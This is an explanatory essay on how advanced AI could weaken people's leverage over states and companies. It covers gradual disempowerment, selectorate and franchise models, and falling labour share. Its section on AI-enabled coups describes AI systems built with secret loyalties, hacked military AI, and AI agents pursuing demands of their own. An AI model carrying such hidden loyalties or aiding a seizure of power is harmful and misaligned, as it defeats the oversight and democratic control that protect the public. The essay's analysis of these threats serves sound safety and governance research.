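# Advanced AI and the urgency of aligning power structures with social interests: the argument and its critics

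## What the argument claims

Power structures are lasting arrangements, such as states, companies and markets, that let some people decide what happens to others. One of the oldest questions in political thought is how to make them act in the interests of the people under them, and elections, courts and trade unions are partial answers. In the mid-2020s, several researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) began to argue that the question is becoming more urgent. They argued that governments and companies treat most people tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that AI systems that could do the same work would weaken that need. The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

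### A case without AI: the water in Flint

In 2014 Flint, a city in the US state of Michigan, began to take its drinking water from the local river. By then the state had appointed an emergency manager, an official who takes over the powers of a city's elected government when the city is in financial distress. The river water was highly corrosive, the water department did nothing to control the corrosion, and toxic amounts of lead reached people's taps. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report* lists when different users got other water. The car maker General Motors stopped using the river water on 13 October 2014 because it was damaging parts. On 12 January 2015 the state began to supply bottled water to its own employees in the city. Residents had complained of discoloured and foul-tasting water throughout, but they did not return to the old supply from Detroit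 until 16 October 2015, a year and three days after General Motors stopped using the river water.

Social interests are what the people affected by an institution want or need, taken together. These interests usually conflict. For example, cheaper water for one household may mean higher taxes for another, and people disagree about how to add up such gains and losses. Flint is an easy case in this respect, since nobody there wanted lead in the water. Responsiveness is the degree to which an institution changes what it does when the people affected want something else. For more than a year, Michigan's government showed very little responsiveness to Flint's residents.

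One plausible reason is that residents lacked leverage, meaning something they could withhold from an institution (work, taxes, obedience, business, votes) to make it respond. General Motors could take its business elsewhere, and the state presumably wanted its employees at work. Residents could vote, but the officials they elected no longer controlled the water. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission wrote of a lack of "political clout" and traced it to a century of racial segregation in housing, schools and jobs. This fits the leverage explanation, because segregation leaves people with less to bargain with, but the dates alone cannot prove that bargaining power decided who got clean water first.

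Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can reverse it or impose a penalty. In *Final Report*, a task force set up by Michigan's governor concluded that appointing the emergency managers had removed the checks and public accountability that come with elected local government (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016). Legitimacy is a justified right to exercise power. It differs from the ability to exercise power, which the managers had, and from a general belief that someone has the right. The managers held office under a state law, but the commission judged that the law violated the principle of representative government.

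The state finally acted largely because people outside the chain of command persisted. Davis and colleagues credit residents, experts willing to challenge officials, and investigative reporters. People with little to withhold can therefore sometimes force a response by other means, although in Flint this took a year, during which residents were drinking the water.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

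People exercise explicit control over institutions when they vote, sue or choose one shop over another. Institutions may also serve people without anyone steering them, because they cannot run otherwise, and this is called implicit alignment. For example, a factory owner who needs healthy workers has a reason to care about the town's water even if no law requires it. The word "alignment" comes from AI research, where it means getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends. An AI system can be perfectly aligned in that sense while the company or ministry using it works against the public.

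*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds the best-known form of the argument on this distinction. The paper first circulated in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, its term for humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any sudden seizure of power.

It makes six claims:

- Economies, states and other large societal systems at present produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
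- Explicit control and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought together keep them that way. The reliance is easy to overlook, because no one has seen a society without it.
- If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
- Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
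- Failures spread between systems. Wealth buys political influence, for example, and political influence brings in more wealth.
- If economy, culture and state drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect events, perhaps even to secure their own subsistence. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The opening claim is more modest than it may look. Kulveit and colleagues call today's societal systems only "fairly aligned", and in a footnote they decline to judge whether those systems are just. A reader who thinks existing institutions are deeply unfair can still accept the argument, provided those institutions could become much worse.

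The argument depends mostly on the claim that both kinds of influence weaken together. It is easy to see why implicit alignment would fade once institutions no longer need people, but less obvious why explicit control would, since people don't need jobs to vote. According to the paper, votes and laws bind the powerful partly because governments depend on people to carry out orders and pay taxes. If elections can hold a government to its duties without it depending on people in these ways, the argument is much weaker.

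### Who would lose power, and to whom

Writers on the subject have two different fears, which they often fail to distinguish. One is that a few people gain power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, begins with how power is distributed now. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men own around a trillion dollars. Even so, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as one per cent. Large projects also need many people who are more or less willing to work on them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with enough AI workers could act without such people's consent. It might then seize a government with automated forces,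 or grow so rich that governments no longer constrain it, while keeping the public too confused to organise.

The other fear, described by Kulveit and colleagues, is that people as a whole lose influence to automated systems without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to a rival that does not, and an army that waits for human judgement loses to a faster one. After enough such steps, owners and ministers are only nominally in charge, approving proposals they can no longer understand.

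*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, accepts much of the concern that a few people could gain too much power, but doubts that people as a whole would lose it. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners intend, income that once went to wages will go to the human owners of capital. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The essay guesses that a loss of power by all people, with AI that works as intended, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't work as intended. The estimate is rough and comes from rough notes, but it rests on a good question about who would force the heads of a few powerful organisations to give up their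 own power.

The same essay sketches a possible reply, a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and the minority who insist on the truth own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Nobody can stop these trends. The scenario is coherent, but it requires several things to go wrong at once.

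The case for urgently aligning power structures with social interests does not depend heavily on this dispute. In both versions most people lose the leverage they have now, and the essay agrees that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour has little economic value. The argument can rest on the fear of a powerful few, which is the easier version to defend. It needs the other version only to support the further claim that even the powerful would lose out.

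### Important and more urgent

A problem is important if much depends on solving it, and it becomes more urgent when something changes so that delay does more harm than before. Bad government has always been an important problem, so its importance cannot show that AI makes it more urgent now. Something else must have changed, and there are four candidates.

AI may increase the harm from the same degree of misalignment. An agency that cares little about the people it deals with does more damage once it can watch and sort all of them cheaply. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, call this "capacity without constraint", where AI makes states and large organisations more capable and lowers their monitoring costs, while rights of appeal do not change.

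Kulveit and colleagues stress that the misalignment itself may grow if institutions that now have reasons to serve people lose those reasons.

The time available to align power structures with social interests may shrink. Weyl and colleagues point out that earlier adaptations, such as those to industrialisation and electrification, took decades of deliberate investment in new organisations, skills and laws. They want a comparable effort now, which they call "reverse alignment". It means preparing institutions for AI as well as AI for its users. A society that reforms itself faster than earlier ones did can still be too slow if it has less time than reform takes.

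Finally, mistakes may become harder to undo. Flint could switch back to its old water supply, but it could not undo its residents' exposure to lead. 80,000 Hours expects an AI-backed regime to last unusually long, because strikes and uprisings achieve nothing when all economic and military activity is automated, and because AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

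These changes can occur separately. A change that nobody can reverse later is urgent even if it is slow, and a fast change may matter little if the next government can repeal it.

### The argument in premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Power structures serve social interests only in part, and they do so because explicit control or leverage makes them.
2. Leverage does a large share of this work, and explicit control partly depends on it.
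3. Advanced AI lets institutions run with much less human work. People's leverage falls, and the misalignment grows.
4. Advanced AI also lets institutions pursue their existing aims more effectively, so the same misalignment does more harm.
5. These changes come faster than societies can build other ways to make institutions respond.
6. People who have lost their leverage will find it very hard to win back their influence.

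Therefore aligning power structures with social interests is more urgent than it was before advanced AI.

A weaker version of the conclusion does not need all the premises. Premise 4, on more effective institutions, would add urgency even if everyone kept their jobs. But the strong conclusion, that societies have limited time to act, depends on premises 3 (loss of leverage), 5 (speed) and 6 (difficulty of reversal) together.

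Premises 3 and 5 depend on what AI can do and how fast that is changing. By June 2026 AI models had begun to help build their own successors, according to data from the AI company Anthropic that Weyl and colleagues cite. They judge that these models' abilities are growing far faster than the institutions meant to govern them can adapt. That pace makes premise 5 worth taking seriously, but it does not establish premise 3. The research group METR tests AI systems mostly on software work, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge a piece of work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Much of what institutions need from people, such as nursing or policing, is neither software nor easy to score.

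Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some deny premise 3 because they doubt that AI will become capable enough to replace most human work. Others think AI systems loyal to their users would be enough. They accept that people may lose their jobs but deny that they would lose their influence, since everyone could have a tireless and truthful AI representative. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* leans toward this second view and also denies premise 5. It argues that, because the harm would come gradually, people can be expected to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then with the help of powerful AI, so most of the work can wait. This conclusion directly challenges the claim that the problem is urgent, but it holds only if people can still act once the harm is plain.

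Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, denies premise 5 on other grounds and also doubts premise 6. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would check it, and so portray society as passive in its own decline. He expects organised resistance and open conflict, and thinks events could branch or reverse. His examples include the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. This is a fair objection to any forecast of smooth decline, but his examples don't fully support his case. He grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the screenwriters could strike because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance of that kind depends on leverage that, under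 premise 3, would decline. He also doesn't promise that conflict would end well for most people.

Critics who say that the problem is older than AI mainly dispute premise 2. They doubt that institutions were ever aligned enough with social interests for there to be much to lose. If the powerful never had to give ordinary people much in return for their work and obedience, then ordinary people lose little when machines replace both.

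## How rulers' need for cooperation makes them responsive

Rulers have sometimes shared power with ordinary people. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, elites in several European countries extended the vote to poor men who were likely to use it to raise taxes on the rich. Scholars disagree about why, but if elites did this because they feared the people or could not govern without them, then AI systems that removed the fear and the need would also remove a reason for rulers to respond to what people want.

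### Why a promise to share was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, treat the vote as a way for a rich ruling elite to make a believable promise to share its income with a poor majority. In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. At such a moment the elite would rather share its income than lose everything, but the poor know that it will have no reason to keep sharing once the moment passes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two economists and Simon Johnson that year's prize in economics, calls this a commitment problem. Extending the vote solves it because the poor majority then sets taxes itself, even when a revolt is unlikely.

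A numerical example shows when the elite has to go that far. Suppose the poor receive 30 per period when the elite shares nothing and 70 when the elite buys them off. Each period has a one-in-four chance of a threatened revolt. People value income one period away at 0.9 times the same income now, income two periods away at 0.81 times, and so on. A steady income of 1 per period is therefore worth 10 in total, so a steady 30 is worth 300 to the poor.

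Suppose a threatening period arrives, and the elite promises to pay off the poor whenever revolt threatens. The poor get 70 at once. In each later period they have a one-quarter chance of getting 70 and a three-quarters chance of getting 30, which averages 40. An income of 40 a period is worth 400, or 360 if it starts one period from now, so the promise is worth 70 + 360 = 430.

Whether 430 is enough depends on what the poor could get by revolting:

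- **Revolt yields 60 a period, or 600 in total.** The poor would reject the promise and revolt. The elite can't offer more than 70, because in the model people move their wealth out of the taxable economy once taxes pass a certain rate. It can still extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that poor voters would then take the full 70 in every period. Suppose, more cautiously, that they get 65, which is worth 650. This beats 600, so the vote prevents the revolt.
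- **Revolt yields 40 a period, or 400.** Temporary payments suffice, and the elite keeps power. It doesn't even have to pay the full 70, since about 61 in each threatening period makes the promise worth 400.
- **Revolt yields 20 a period, or 200.** The elite need concede nothing, because doing nothing already gives the poor 300.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, but these sums follow from the example's figures.

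AI-run policing would lower the value of revolt. In the model every revolt succeeds, so the example needs an added chance of failure. Suppose a successful revolt is worth 600 and people who rebel and fail lose everything. If policing cuts the chance of success to two in three, an attempt is worth 400, and the elite can make do with temporary payments. At one in three it is worth 200, and the elite can stop paying altogether. The poor are no richer or more content than before, but the elite have less reason to respond to them because a revolt is less likely to succeed.

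The result also depends on what happens to people whose attempt fails. If they go back to their old 30 a period, even a one-in-three chance of success makes an attempt worth 400, and the elite still has to pay. A state that can identify and punish every participant therefore weakens its people's bargaining position, just as a state with overwhelming force does.

Making unrest rarer has a different effect from making it hopeless. If revolt threatened in four periods out of five, the promise of payments would be worth 628 to the poor, because they could count on collecting nearly all the time. They would accept it, and the elite would never have to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state while power stayed with a Prussian oligarchy. Policing that made chances to revolt rarer,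 but no weaker when they came, would make temporary promises less believable and could push an elite towards extending the vote. AI would free rulers from this pressure only if it made revolt worth much less or ended the chances to revolt completely.

### How far the model fits history, and what it assumes

The timing of reform gives the model some support. In Sweden, conservatives in parliament defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917. They gave way in 1918, after an economic crisis and worker protests that the upper classes believed were the start of a revolution. Germany became a democracy in 1919, after its army had collapsed. The British prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform said he meant to prevent a revolution.

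Acemoglu and Robinson consider three alternatives to fear of revolt as the reason elites extended the vote. Elites may have come to believe in equality, parties may have wanted the new voters' support, or the middle classes may have wanted the poor as allies. Against the first, they argue that egalitarian ideas had circulated throughout Europe for decades before Germany and Sweden acted on them. Against the second, they point out that British Conservatives lost the election that followed their own extension of the vote. But they grant that British women gained the vote mostly because attitudes changed, and they call the American evidence more mixed. Fear of revolt was probably one strong reason among several, so if it disappeared, the case for sharing power would be weaker but would not vanish.

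The model also treats the poor as one actor, but a revolt needs thousands of people to take a risk together, each unsure whether the others will join. Acemoglu and Robinson set this difficulty aside. Surveillance works largely by making it worse, so if anything their model understates how much AI-run policing could do to prevent revolt.

A more important assumption is that the elite can never take the vote back. If this were true, a fall in the value of revolt would harm people who still have no vote but do little harm to those already living in democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that excluding voters becomes costly once they have formed parties, but they acknowledge that coups happen. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. *Theory of Political Transitions* notes that Latin American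 officers have staged many coups to reduce redistribution. The vote is thus a lasting commitment only as long as it is hard to take away, which depends on how many people's help a ruler needs to do so.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory, as set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020), divides a country's people by their part in choosing its leader. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in the choice, such as all eligible voters or all members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy it is roughly half the voters, and in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials.

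Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) illustrate the central idea with a fixed budget. Suppose a leader has 100 million to spend and can either divide it among the members of the winning coalition or spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 300 to every person in the country. In a coalition of 500, each member could get 200,000 and would prefer the money. In a coalition of 500,000, each could get only 200 and would prefer the water. Members begin to prefer the water when the coalition grows past about 333,000, because an equal share of the money is then less than 300. Even a selfish leader with a large enough coalition therefore supplies clean water to the whole country, including people whose support the leader doesn't need.

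Members of a small coalition are also more loyal than their pay alone would explain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, assume that a challenger who takes power will eventually replace the people who helped with others the challenger prefers. If a million people are eligible, a supporter who defects has a one in 2,000 chance of a lasting place in the next coalition if it has 500 members, and a one in two chance if it has 500,000. Members of the small coalition will therefore stay for much less than 200,000 each, and the leader can keep the difference.

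The theory fits some broad facts. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats, while people live about 14 years longer in democracies than under despotic rule. But democracies also differ from dictatorships in many other ways, including wealth. Clarke and Stone (2008) found in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the theory's main statistical tests suffered from omitted variable bias, which occurs when an analysis leaves out something that affects the result. The theory's proponents accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. This dispute doesn't undermine the logic of the example, but the statistics aren't reliable enough to show precise effects.

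In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why advanced AI would weaken this incentive. They argue that leaders will still want to stay in power and will still have to persuade a majority to re-elect them. That is correct as long as elections decide who governs. But the constitution sets only the official size of the coalition a leader needs, and the real size depends on how many soldiers, police officers, judges and officials would have to go along if the leader ignored an election. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader who officially needs 500,000 supporters may really need 500. In the clean water example, the spending would then have to compete with payments of 200,000 per supporter.

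Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders generally want to shrink the coalition they depend on, and that its members usually resist because none of them knows who would have to go. They describe how Saddam Hussein did it in July 1979, within days of becoming president of Iraq. At a filmed meeting of the country's leading figures, he announced a plot, which was probably invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time. Armed guards removed those who would not leave, and the state later executed 22 of the 68. The survivors cheered, but Hussein still needed them and the guards.

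Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the threat of revolt to the theory, and their result is less comforting than Acemoglu and Robinson's. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, help people to organise against the government. A leader who faces a possible uprising can therefore either give people more, so that they no longer want to rebel, or take these freedoms away, so that they no longer can. In their simulation, leaders with a coalition of fewer than 39 people are safe from revolt because nobody can organise, and leaders with more than 662 are safe because people are fairly content. In between, leaders cut freedoms if the coalition is smaller than about 494 and extend public goods if it is larger. These numbers are for one invented country, but the pattern is general. Revenue that needs little labour, such as oil income, pushes leaders further towards repression.

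In this model, repression reduces tax revenue because people who cannot speak, meet or inform themselves are less productive. AI could reduce that loss if leaders used it to monitor people closely enough to stop them organising while leaving them free to work. A leader who would once have bought off an uprising might then find it cheaper to prevent one by surveillance.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

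Both theories treat force as something a ruler has, but in practice a ruler gives an order and other people decide whether to carry it out. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, tried to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. On paper, they controlled nearly every armed organisation in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The plotters prepared an assault, but commanders of the units assigned to it, including the KGB's own special forces, would not go ahead. The coup collapsed on its third day.

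Civilian officials can refuse as well. In October 1973 US President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next in line dismissed Cox. Nixon could keep asking until he found someone willing, so the refusals did not stop the dismissal, but they made the order public and politically damaging. A new prosecutor continued the investigation, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

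Research on mass movements suggests that such refusals often decide the outcome. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each classed as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, that aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. They judged success by comparing each campaign's stated aims with what happened within two years of its end. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that the state met with violence, defections by security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not individual desertions.

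Soldiers may abandon a regime because they see it is already losing, which would make their defection partly a result of the campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so their data cannot show whether the defection or the success came first, and they call their causal claims tentative. The data also omit movements that a state crushed at the start, which probably makes resistance look more effective than it is.

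They had also expected nonviolent campaigns to win over more soldiers than violent ones, but found no significant difference. Their later work gives more weight to the size and variety of a movement. Levine's summary of their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns brought about defections. One reason is that a broad movement is likely to include people with personal ties to the police or army. A review of the book in E-International Relations cites the book's estimate that defections raise the probability of success by 60 per cent. This is a much smaller effect than the earlier quadrupling, though the two figures measure different things.

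Even the smaller figure means that people have leverage without owning anything or casting a vote. They have it because, to confront a crowd, the state has to send human beings, some of whom have relatives in it and all of whom must go on living in the country afterwards. Robots would have neither concern, and could refuse only if someone had designed them to.

### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) asks what would happen if rulers no longer needed human soldiers and officials. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI was far from this when the paper appeared in April 2025. The paper identifies several conditions that would make a coup easier. Leaders could openly staff an institution with AI systems that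 obey only them. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve their institution but work for someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Secret loyalty is the least familiar of these. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company that has replaced most of its researchers with AI. This person could order the company's systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Years later, an army might buy equipment that had passed every test but still obeyed someone outside the chain of command. Testing can help, but how much depends on what auditors can access. In an experiment the paper cites, teams that could study a model's training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

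The paper describes four routes to a coup with military AI and a further group that relies on older methods. It proposes a safeguard for each:

| Route | How it would work | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader even when the orders are illegal | Spread control so that no one person commands enough systems for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI serves someone outside the chain of command | Buy from several independent developers, and train AI to refuse to help insert hidden loyalties |
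| Hacking | A group with far better AI disables some systems and seizes others | Use the strongest hacking AI first to find and repair weak points in vital systems |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private force before anyone notices | Close government oversight of weapons development |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | A leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and legal manoeuvres | Bar government AI from serving partisan interests |

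The attacker would not need to control a whole army. Davidson and colleagues list coups that succeeded with very few troops, including 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the armed forces stood aside, often because they believed the outcome was already decided. In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has succeeded.

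These small coups also show that relying on human soldiers does not always prevent a seizure of power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all with human soldiers. The need for cooperation has been a strong barrier mainly in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Those countries could also lose the most if machines replaced soldiers.

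Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and reject any order that would help a coup. In principle, these systems could be better than soldiers at refusing such orders, because they would have no careers or families to threaten. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training but expect resistance. Armed forces may not want weapons that overrule a commander on a point of law, and in a constitutional crisis the law itself may be in dispute. An AI system also has less information than a soldier about its surroundings, so a leader could deceive it more easily. And because copies of one AI system would probably all respond the same way, a leader who found an argument that worked on one could use it on the rest, whereas soldiers make up their minds separately.

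Most of the other safeguards use rules to make leaders depend on other people's cooperation again, as the need for soldiers once did without any rule. If several officials must approve an order, for example, the leader cannot act alone. In selectorate terms, the rule sets a minimum size for the winning coalition. But a rule is an explicit control that someone has to keep in force. Unlike the need for soldiers, an approval procedure is something a president with enough support could abolish.

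Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they reply that a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. These are good reasons to expect the safeguards to deter some attempts. They are all strongest before any leader commands an automated force, because afterwards opponents have less power to resist. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before the machines they govern, and Davidson and colleagues want preparation to begin at once.

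### New weapons and AI agents with demands of their own

Goldstein and Salib accept much of Acemoglu and Robinson's account. In their view, democracy lets elites commit to sharing, and it lasts because only broad consent or a coup can withdraw the vote. But they see that if AI eliminates the risk of revolution, elites have no special reason to agree to redistribution. They call it "difficult to say" whether the risk will fall, and they offer two reasons why it might not.

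The first is that technology may arm citizens as well as the state. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis that progress may make hugely destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Rulers would then have more to fear from their citizens.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor will revolt only if they would get more from revolt than they have now. A weapon that makes victory more likely raises the value of revolt, but one that destroys most of what the winners would inherit lowers it. If a new weapon guarantees success but destroys so much that the poor would get only 20 a period, revolt is worth 200. That is less than the 300 they have by keeping quiet, so the elite has no reason to believe their threat to revolt. Weapons therefore help citizens in this model only if they are precise enough to defeat a government without ruining the country.

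Such weapons would also be a poor substitute for mass refusal. A strike or a large demonstration carries weight because it needs many people, and their demands are likely to be widely shared. A weapon that a few people can use gives them power whatever they want. A government cannot make concessions to every small group that might acquire one, so it is more likely to watch everybody more closely. Bostrom discusses intensive preventive policing as a way to survive a vulnerable world. Violent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data also succeeded only half as often as nonviolent ones. However, those conflicts involved human armies, and much of the advantage of nonviolence may disappear if there are no soldiers to win over. Citizens could then find both violent and nonviolent resistance harder than before.

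Goldstein and Salib also reply that rulers who replaced people with AI agents would have to bargain with the agents. These agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers they serve. If they own very little, they may demand taxes and transfers as the poor once did, and rulers will again have to make believable promises.

This requires AI agents that can refuse to work and that want something for themselves. But developers are trying to build systems that do what their owners intend, and a ruler planning a coup would look for the most obedient ones. The reply is weakest in the case Davidson and colleagues fear most, where the AI is loyal to one person. It is stronger if developers fail to make AI obedient. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes a country with AI must trust the AI to hand over power afterwards, and can't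 easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. That risk might deter a cautious plotter.

Even if AI agents bargain and win concessions, ordinary people gain only if they share in them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model they would, because the state cannot target payments at particular people, so whatever one poor person wins, all poor people receive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith criticise this assumption because real rulers buy off some groups and leave out others. AI agents could become the winning coalition of a ruler who depended on them, and receive computing power, legal rights or a share of the profits while the human population received nothing.

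People would do better if the agents happened to want public goods, such as impartial courts, or if humans and AI agents both voted and had to form majorities together. Goldstein and Salib favour bringing AI agents into the political order in some such way, but warn that an AI voter that can be copied at will could break the system. People would then keep some influence, but it would depend on the rules about who may vote and on allies whose interests might later change. They would no longer be protected, as the crowds in Moscow were, by the possibility that armed men would decide not to shoot.

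## What changes when a state no longer lives on its citizens' work

Even a government that didn't need human soldiers would need revenue. Governments now get their revenue largely from what people earn, which gives them a reason to want people educated, healthy and willing to work. That reason would weaken if AI systems did the work and their owners paid the taxes.

### What wages pay for

In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes brought in about half of the US federal government's revenue. Payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, brought in another third or so, and corporate taxes about a tenth. In Britain, income tax and national insurance (a payroll tax) raise roughly two-fifths of government receipts. Income taxes also fall on dividends and rents, so these figures overstate what comes directly from work, but they leave out the sales taxes workers pay when they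 spend their wages.

The share of income that goes to workers is falling. In the United States, pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970 to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead measures pay as a share of the output of businesses outside farming. That share fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). In Taiwan, employees' share of gross domestic product fell from about 50 per cent in the early 1990s to 41.3 per cent in 2025 (the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*).

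AI cannot have caused most of the decline in labour's share of income. The American decline began in the 1970s, and economists attribute it to cheaper computers, imports, the rise of a few very profitable companies and weaker unions. Taiwan's recent fall is indirectly linked to AI. Tsai Yu-tai, an official at the national statistics office, explains that the AI boom has enlarged the electronics industry, which needs a lot of machinery and relatively few workers. Labour's share can therefore fall without AI replacing anyone. Tsai adds that households receive part of company profits as dividends, so the wage share understates what they get.

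Labour's share has also fallen slowly so far. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a drop of 1.6 per cent over the latest year, or a little under one percentage point. At that pace, a share of 53 per cent would fall to about 45 per cent in ten years. A state would still depend heavily on its workers at that level, so the argument depends on the share falling much faster than it has so far.

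A formula shows what a steep fall would do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing AI use, take it from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, so that 1 − α is labour's share. The term ε measures how strongly the taxable income from work shrinks as the tax on it rises, for example because people work less. Suppose ε is 0.5. If labour gets half of all income, the ceiling is 40 per cent of GDP. If labour gets a fifth, the ceiling is 18 per cent, and if it gets a twentieth, just under 5 per cent. Rich countries on average collect about a third of GDP in taxes of all kinds. With labour's share at a fifth, a government could tax work to the limit and still not pay for a state of the present size.

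The state can collect as much money from workers as before even if labour's share of output falls. If AI doubled output while that share halved, total wages would stay the same. But the state would then lose a smaller part of its income if people stopped working, and workers' leverage over the state comes from the threat of that loss.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave this worry its best-known name in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. Silicon Valley technology companies offer free meals and do their employees' laundry because skilled staff could otherwise leave for a competitor. States build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property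 produce more for them to tax.

Suppose AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Companies stop hiring, and wages and income tax disappear. The money goes to whoever owns the AI systems and the things they need, such as chips, electricity and land, so the state taxes those owners instead. Schools no longer pay for themselves through their pupils' later taxes. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state has lost its financial reason to employ them. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to pay everyone an income might also fall behind rival states that let the companies reinvest. In the extreme case, companies sell mainly to one another and to governments, and no longer need ordinary people even as customers.

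Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI will not run out. Oil states have a long-term reason to develop their people's skills, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do, because their oil will run out. A state living on AI would not have that reason.

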